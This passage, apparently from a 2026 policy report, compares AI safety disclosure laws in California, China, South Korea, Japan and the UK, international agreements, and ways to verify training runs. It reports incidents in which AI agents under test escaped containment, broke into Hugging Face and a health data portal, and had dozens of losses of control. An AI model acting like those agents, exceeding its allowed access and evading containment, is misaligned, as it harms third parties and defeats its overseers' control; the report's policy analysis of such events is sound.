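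The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Newsom planned to issue an executive order that week so agencies could start preparing. But only legislation can give agencies the power to shut down a model. Newsom told reporters that leaving the matter to the next administration would delay it by five or six months, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

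An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Newsom would prefer a special session, which Wolffe says would let a law take effect immediately. But California's constitution requires a two-thirds vote for a law to take effect immediately. A law passed by a simple majority in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass a law that takes effect immediately, but a few reluctant members could demand a weaker bill in return for their votes.

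### Should disclosure have come first?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued in 2024 that legislators knew too little to write limits on models. Eight California members of Congress called the bill's underlying concerns "hypothetical" and urged Governor Newsom to reject it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He wanted more evidence first, but he agreed with Senator Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

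Later events weakened some of these reasons. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His point about high-risk settings makes sense for a model that decides who gets a loan or medical treatment, but models can also cause harm before they are deployed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that Newsom's September order also asked agencies to consider a kill switch, an idea from the bill he had vetoed.

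Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because the bill had several triggers. He is probably right about its reporting requirement. The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of controls. Unlike most of SB 53's categories, this definition didn't require an injury. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report, although it could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which would be much worse than the attack itself.

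It is far less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on unreasonable risk didn't apply to a model used only for training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI would have argued that its hacking test was a reasonable evaluation. Neither the kill switch nor a California shutdown order would have helped much, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The annual audits might have uncovered weak containment in advance, but only if the auditors had examined how OpenAI isolated its tests.

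This history gives a good argument to those who want to require disclosure first. In 2024 legislators focused on the release of models, but the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Singer, Bateman and colleagues warned of this danger, saying that early rules may entrench the wrong practices. A spokesperson for Newsom made a related point, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

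Starting with disclosure works only if the disclosures give legislators the evidence they need to write the next law. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, so what legislators know about it comes mainly from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary publications, the outside investigators OpenAI let in, and journalists. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state policy by about two years. That estimate is speculative, but under SB 1047 California would at least have had mandatory audits in place when the attack happened.

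The sponsors of the three state disclosure laws no longer think disclosure is enough. In September they called on AI companies to negotiate a shared framework for slowing development, with outside verification (Senator Andrew Gounardes, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They said the framework wouldn't replace government action and that the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

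In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a package service, and Anthropic misconfigured its tests. These failures are direct evidence for minimum standards on isolating dangerous tests, monitoring agents and protecting their logs. They are weaker evidence for a cap on AI research done by AI, since none of the publicly described attacks came from a model designing its successor. Supporters of the cap rely on forecasts instead, and argue that by the time such an incident occurred, people might already have lost control.

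## Rules in China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China and South Korea require companies to send safety information to officials, and the public sees little of it. Japan and the United Kingdom have no binding disclosure duties for frontier models, so their governments depend on developers to cooperate.

| Country | Law and start | What companies disclose | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
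| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| | Labelling measures, September 2025 | That content came from AI | Users and online platforms | Penalties under other laws |
| | Cybersecurity incident measures, November 2025 | Serious incidents on a company's network | CAC, police or sector regulator | Penalties under other laws |
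| South Korea | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Risk assessments and safety measures for the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Order to correct, then a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring it |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force September 2025 | Information that officials request | Central government | None |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Voluntary access to models | AI Security Institute | None |

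### China: a file for every public chatbot

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and business uses that don't serve the public, so a company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't have to file anything under them.

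Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Officials read the phrase broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. Before launch, the company assesses its own service and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can test the service itself before passing the file to Beijing. The file normally contains:

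- the security assessment;
- the agreement with users;
- the rules for workers who label training data;
- the list of blocked keywords;
- the questions used to test the model.

A separate algorithm filing describes the algorithm's type and purpose.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by the national standards committee SAC/TC260, gives detailed instructions for the security assessment. It lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. A provider must keep at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to 90% of those. A national standard took over this general approach in November 2025.

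California sets no pass mark, so China's rules are stricter in this respect. But a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass China's test, which may be tolerable for rude remarks but is far too lenient for instructions on making a nerve agent. The 2024 requirements also called for providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons, but set no test or threshold for any of these dangers.

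No binding Chinese rule requires developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk or to report dangerous capabilities they find internally. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but does not specify what developers must report. Under the Interim Measures, however, officials can inspect a provider and require it to explain its algorithms and the source, size and type of its training data.

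Under the labelling measures, the public learns about a model's output but not about the model itself. Providers must add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people, and write their name or code into the file's metadata. Platforms check the metadata and warn users about content that appears to come from AI.

China's incident deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days. An ordinary company has four hours to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. An incident qualifies if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The operator of the affected network must make the report. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would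 have to report the attack, but the developer might not have to unless its own network was also affected. A test that only revealed a dangerous ability wouldn't count as an incident.

The CAC publishes lists of services whose filings have been accepted, with each service's name, provider, and place and date of filing. The algorithm register adds a short description of how each algorithm works and what it is for. The public can therefore check whether a chatbot has completed the filing process, but cannot see how it scored, which questions it failed or what officials made the company change.

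### South Korea: safety reports to a ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. The EU and California already had such duties in force, so South Korea's were first only among national laws.

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for the duties on "high-performance" AI at 10^26 operations of cumulative training computation, the same as in the American state laws. A system may also have to meet two criteria listed by the US International Trade Administration: it must use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of affecting fundamental rights broadly. According to Korean press reports in January, the ministry knew of no model anywhere that met all the criteria, although a few had probably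 passed 10^26 operations. The extra criteria exempt large but harmless models and also give developers more grounds to argue that their models aren't covered.

A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts describes a draft notice that sets four deadlines:

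- three months after the ministry confirms that the system is covered;
- one month after a material change or the discovery of a new risk;
- seven days after a serious incident;
- every year after that.

If the final notice keeps the one-month rule, that rule will be the most useful of the four countries' rules for catching a dangerous test result, because it applies once a risk is found, even if no one has been hurt. SB 53, by contrast, requires only periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. The Korean act can also apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market, and large ones without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. It is less clear whether a foreign laboratory would have to report on a model it had never offered in Korea.

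None of these reports has to be public. The act does require some publication for a different category, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems used in sensitive areas such as nuclear power, transport and education. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall into both categories, in which case both sets of duties apply. Under the draft decree summarised in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, providers of high-impact systems post the key contents of their risk management plans on their websites, so Koreans may learn more about the risks of a system used in schools than about those of its underlying model.

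The sanctions are weak. A company that neglects its safety duties first receives an order to correct the failure, and is fined only if it disobeys. The maximum fine, $20,000, is about 16 seconds' revenue for the developer with $40 billion a year in the earlier example. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily. The suspension lasts at least a year, so no fine is likely before late January 2027. A grace period is reasonable while companies learn a new law, but even after the suspension ends, a $20,000 fine will hardly persuade a large developer to hand over a damaging result. The developer's reputation with the Korean government and Korean customers is probably a stronger incentive.

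### Japan: requests without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The act mainly aims to encourage AI research and use. It set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister. In December 2025, the government adopted a national AI plan and guidelines on the responsible development of AI.

Article 7 of the act obliges businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. The act sets no compute threshold, requires no safety report and imposes no fines. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people. Officials were responding to a harm that newspapers had already reported. They would find it much harder to make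 such a request about a test that nobody outside the company knew about.

Japan's approach is defensible. Its government can revise guidelines in months, older laws on crime, privacy and copyright still apply, and a foreign developer may speak more openly to officials who can't fine it. Large companies also tend to take official advice seriously in Japan, where the government can embarrass them by publicising a refusal. But the approach works best on companies that care what Japanese officials think. A developer with no office or major customers in Japan has little to lose by staying silent. Some developers also report voluntarily through the Hiroshima process, which Japan started when it led the G7.

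### The United Kingdom: access by invitation

Britain has considerable expertise in testing frontier models but no legal right to obtain them. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, examines models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. In September 2026 it became clear that another government could easily disrupt those arrangements.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before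 release, so it still had access to at least one leading developer's models.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before other countries received them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that the administration had dropped the request, leaving British access in place.

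Two parliamentary committees have asked for an AI statute. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called on 14 September for an AI bill and a single regulator that could impose transparency requirements and punish violations. It found that existing British law applies mostly to the organisations that use AI, and that regulators can't test a system before release or stop the release. The data protection regulator, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That may be right about personal data, but data protection law wasn't designed to reveal whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

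The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) found that voluntary cooperation on frontier models guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents, and provides no way to resolve disagreements about safety between the institute and a company. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and tests, and block a release. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents. Separating the two bodies makes sense because developers may be more open with scientists who can't punish them, but they would soon become guarded if the institute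 passed everything it learned to the regulator.

The government has not committed to such a bill. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises a different bill, on cybersecurity, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As described there, the bill would not cover the results of a developer's safety tests. The government has also promised the institute an extra £120 million, which will pay for more testing but won't oblige anyone to supply a model.

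### Would a dangerous test result get out?

Suppose a developer's staff find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company postpones the release and prefers not to tell anyone.

| Country | Would the government find out? | Would the public? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably not before a public launch, unless officials asked; the filing tests might miss it even then | No |
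| South Korea | Probably, if the law covers the model and the draft one-month rule becomes final | No duty to publish |
| Japan | Only if the company told officials or answered a request | Only if the company or officials chose to publish |
| United Kingdom | Only if the company told the AI Security Institute or let it test the model | Only if the company or the institute chose to publish |

South Korea does best on paper, but its fine is small, so the outcome depends on the company's honesty. Britain might do better in practice if the developer cooperates, because the institute's scientists could find an ability that the company's testers had missed. None of the four countries guarantees by law that the public would hear of the result.

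Filing protects details that are too dangerous to publish. It also lets Chinese officials keep a service off the market without waiting for journalists or customers to react. But outsiders can't point out what the officials forgot to ask. China's assessments cover political speech in great detail and biological weapons hardly at all, which reflects the government's priorities more than the relative size of the dangers. If the Korean ministry received an alarming report and did nothing, voters would have no way of knowing.

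Officials can also keep the public informed without a law. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. His office published the letter the next day. But the letter was a general warning about the technology. Officials would find it harder to publish a damaging result about one company's model if they needed that company's permission to test its next one.

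People in all four countries can read the safety frameworks and system cards that American companies publish under SB 53, so California's law partly makes up for the lack of publication elsewhere. The law helps less with Chinese models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights to spread through the British economy, and notes that most developers of advanced models are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make disclosure a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a British company can download the weights without buying anything from the developer.

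## International agreements on AI disclosure

A national disclosure law has little power over a foreign developer whose model anyone can download. Governments could solve this problem by agreeing on common disclosure duties, but no treaty in force requires developers to disclose test results or report incidents. Existing agreements are listed below.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who discloses what | Recipient | If they don't |
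|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it; not yet in force | States: how they apply the treaty | The other member states | Discussion and negotiation |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Companies: safety frameworks | The public; home governments for sensitive details | No sanction |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Voluntary | Companies: answers to a questionnaire | The OECD, which publishes them | No sanction |
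| OECD incident framework (2025) | Guidance | Whoever adopts it: a standard set of facts about an incident | Depends on who adopts it | No sanction |
| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Voluntary | Companies: statistics on how people use AI | Policymakers and the public | No sanction |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | No disclosure duty | Scientists: a yearly summary of research | UN member states | Not applicable |
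| US-China incident channel (2026) | Political agreement | Governments: serious AI incidents | Each other | Nothing announced |

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its 46 member states had negotiated the text over two years with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty binds states, so a company has to disclose something only if its government makes it do so. Four articles deal with disclosure and risk:

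- **Article 8** requires each state to have adequate rules on transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk, including rules on identifying AI-generated content.
- **Article 9** requires it to ensure that someone is accountable for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- **Article 14** covers systems that could significantly affect human rights. Information about them must go to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected, in enough detail for them to contest a decision.
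- **Article 16** requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, with documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, tests before first use.

None of these articles mentions computing power or dangerous capabilities. They are better suited to a welfare office that uses an algorithm to refuse claims than to a laboratory assessing whether its model can design a virus.

A state must apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 lets it either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the obligations to private companies in full,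 Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. A developer that already complies with the Act probably won't have to do anything more because of the treaty.

The treaty's exemptions matter for frontier models. A state doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, so it seems exempt. But agents that enter a real company's computers can expose its users' private data, so a government could reasonably have decided that the test could interfere with human rights and was not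 exempt.

Each government that joins the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must report what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and companies. It reports to the Conference of the Parties, a body of all the treaty's members, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss a poor report but can't fine anyone, and members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

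The Council of Europe's AI convention had not entered into force by October 2026. Twenty states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China or South Korea. Only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, and the Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification on 15 May. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three.

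### What companies have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a few more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

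The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They agreed to share those sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Each company decides for itself what the exception covers, and no institution is responsible for hearing complaints. SB 53 has since made the central promise legally binding for the largest developers under California's jurisdiction, but it may still be voluntary for other signatories.

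The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework through which companies can explain how they follow the code. The questionnaire's seven parts cover risk assessment, risk management and security, transparency about models, governance and incident handling, the labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. When the OECD analysed the first reports that September, 20 organisations had filed. They described methods such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and publications such as system cards.

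The questions are open-ended, so one company can describe a test in detail while another describes its principles. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, and a company with something to hide can choose not to file. Publication is useful mainly because a Japanese telecoms company and an American laboratory answer the same questions in the same place, which makes gaps easier to see.

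In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria that describe what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. The framework doesn't require anyone to report, but it builds on definitions that could be useful in drafting a treaty. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to such harm. The second term covers near misses, which California's definition mostly leaves out.

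The February 2026 summit in New Delhi did less for safety disclosure than the one in Seoul. Its declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, is not binding. Leading developers separately committed to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Economists will find the statistics useful, but they do not measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack a power grid.

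The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members summarise existing research for governments without recommending particular policies, and their work does not cover military AI. The panel cannot require companies to provide information. The United States voted against the appointment of its members, which also makes the panel unlikely to host inspectors whom American laboratories would have to admit.

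### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during a round of talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments announced the result.

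The White House said that the United States and China had established a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It added that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which gives the Chinese version, doesn't use the American term but otherwise agrees, describing a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House gave no date for the channel to start, no definition of an incident and no list of what each side would share. The Chinese version omits these details too.

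The next exchange was due by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents. United Daily News reported that officials had scheduled the meeting for 27 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the officials' meeting took place.

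The Shenzhen talks produced another agreement, though apparently an informal one. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed more generally that the two countries keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a shared text, the two sides could in good faith interpret the agreement differently.

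For the incident channel to work, a company has to notice an event and tell its government, and the government has to decide that the event is serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other. The United States has no general federal reporting duty, and California officials read their state's law as not covering the Hugging Face attack. If the agents in that attack had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington might have learned of it only because OpenAI chose to speak to law enforcement. China's reporting duty falls on the operator of the attacked network, not necessarily on the developer whose agents attacked it.

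The experts VOA interviewed also disagreed about the threshold. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone, the channel could be used fairly often under Triolo's test, but might not have been used at all in 2026 under Chan's.

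A low threshold would give earlier warning, but each alert would also give a rival information about a weakness in an American or Chinese model. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information. The dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A tariff dispute could therefore interrupt the channel when a warning is needed.

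### The Chernobyl precedent

Governments faced a similar problem in 1986, when the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours that a reactor at Chernobyl had exploded on 26 April. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Within five months, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October.

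The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident at a civil reactor or certain other facilities releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and endanger people in another state. The country where the accident happens must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's time, place and nature. It must then send details that help those states protect themselves, such as the amount released, the weather and the probable cause, and keep them up to date. Each state names a contact point for these messages, and the convention does not provide for fines.

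Much of this would apply to AI. A treaty could require a government to warn any country whose systems a runaway agent had entered, and to share the technical details needed to find and remove it. One case it could have covered is the hijacked German website. In another, Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

The comparison with reactor accidents fails mainly because AI accidents are harder for other countries to detect. Sweden's instruments detected the radiation without Soviet help, so the Soviet Union couldn't hide the accident for long. A cyberattack by an AI agent looks much like one by a person, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI traced them. A state that kept quiet about an AI accident would have a fair chance of never being found out, so a notification duty without inspections is much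 weaker for AI than for reactors.

Unlike nuclear reactors, AI models can also move between countries. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, an accident can begin in a country that had no part in the model's development and has nobody who understands it. The 1986 convention also requires notification only after an accident, while the most valuable warning about AI may come from a test in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Under a similar rule, a laboratory that learned its model could help make a pathogen would have no accident to report.

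### Checking a declaration without taking the secrets

If two countries agreed to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, each could publish a list, as companies publish reports under SB 53. But neither would have much reason to believe the other's list. No court can order China or the United States to produce its records, as a California court can order a company to, so the agreement would need its own way to verify the lists.

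Counting a country's chips can show whether it could have trained a covered model, but not whether it did. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that peak, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. An inspector who visited once a year and counted the chips correctly could not tell whether the chips had been used for such a run or to answer customers' questions.

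Inspectors would have to see what the chips did, but the records of a training run contain the methods and weights that a rival most wants. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check the run without exposing them. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model held in their memory. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but a model altered afterwards would no longer match it. The developer would keep a full record of its training run, and inspectors would pick a few segments at random, rerun them and check the results against the fingerprints. To protect the developer's secrets, the reruns could take place on a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that reported only whether each segment matched.

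The inspectors wouldn't need to repeat the whole run:

chance of detecting a false record = 1 − (1 − share falsified)^(segments checked)

If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments, checking 60 at random would find at least one falsified segment about 95% of the time. If it had falsified only 1%, the same check would find one about 45% of the time, and inspectors would need to check about 300 segments to reach 95%.

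This arithmetic applies only to chips the inspectors know about. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in early December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A data centre full of smuggled chips would not appear in any declaration. Chinese developers are also turning to Chinese-designed chips, so China would have to build the recording function into them and persuade American inspectors that it worked. Each side would suspect that the other's equipment contained a backdoor. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can see them, but a country could split a training run among smaller sites.

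Confirming the size of a training run would not establish what the model can do, which is what matters most for disclosure laws. Inspectors would need to test the model to find out, but governments keep secret the questions that reveal whether a model can design a weapon.

### Proposals for a treaty, and the objections

The proposals differ in how much they would require of a country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. The body would check that a country had adequate rules and enforced them. Members would refuse to import AI products from countries that failed the check or to sell specialised chips to them. Aviation already has a similar system. National regulators would inspect laboratories, which would reduce the risk to secrets but make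 the scheme depend on the regulators' honesty.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced bans on certain AI uses and behaviours. More than 200 prominent people and many organisations supported the call, but no such agreement existed in early December 2025. That November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, went much further and proposed a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, and require monitoring of all but small collections of advanced chips.

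President Trump objects to international AI rules in principle. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is a serious argument against a cap on training, which would hold back the leader most, but it is much weaker against a duty to warn, since a country can report that an agent has escaped and still train the next one.

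Others object that a country could cheat. The incentive would be strong, because a state that secretly exceeded the cap might gain a decisive advantage over rivals that complied. The draft treaty proposes monitoring chips closely enough to catch a violation early, but that is the most intrusive form of inspection, and the two governments that would have to accept it can't yet agree on which chips one may sell to the other.

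A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halve every year the computation needed for a given ability, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A treaty would therefore need a body that could lower its limits without another ratification, and legislatures are reluctant to give foreign officials that power. The Framework Convention has far milder terms, and after two years no state has ratified it.

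Governments also disagree about where to negotiate. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that the UN should play the central role in governing AI, but he also welcomed further talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. The United States and China could settle terms much faster than the UN's 193 members, and they control most of the relevant computing power. But an agreement between them alone wouldn't bind developers in Europe or the Gulf, and countries without a frontier laboratory may see it as a way to keep them from ever having one.

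Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, wants the two governments to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system. They could begin with a shared list of tests that each country requires under its own law. Neither would have to open its laboratories to the other, but each would have to take the other's word that its companies had run the tests.

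## Evidence from other industries on whether disclosure reduces harm

Nobody can yet measure whether the AI disclosure laws reduce harm. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. But governments have required disclosure in other industries for decades, and economists have studied its effects on food poisoning, water quality, mining injuries, identity theft and heart surgery. The results are mixed, and the most famous success is disputed.

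### From a published report to less harm

Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *From Food to Finance*, compared 15 American disclosure systems and found that some worked very well, some moderately and some not at all. In their account, people react to new information, and the organisation that disclosed it then changes its behaviour to protect its competitive position. For this to reduce harm, five things have to happen:

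1. an organisation produces accurate information;
2. someone outside understands it;
3. that person acts on it, for example by buying elsewhere;
4. the organisation notices and changes what it does;
5. the change reduces the harm.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the whole chain would work about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

Disclosure works most reliably when both readers and the companies that disclose use the information as part of their normal routine. Stock analysts read company accounts because that is their job, and managers watch the share price. But readers may use the information for a different purpose than legislators intended. American nutrition labels were meant to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers used them to lose weight. These shoppers counted calories but often ate as much saturated fat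 as before, so they acted on the labels without reducing the most serious risks.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared eighteen American and international disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was supposed to help.

### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

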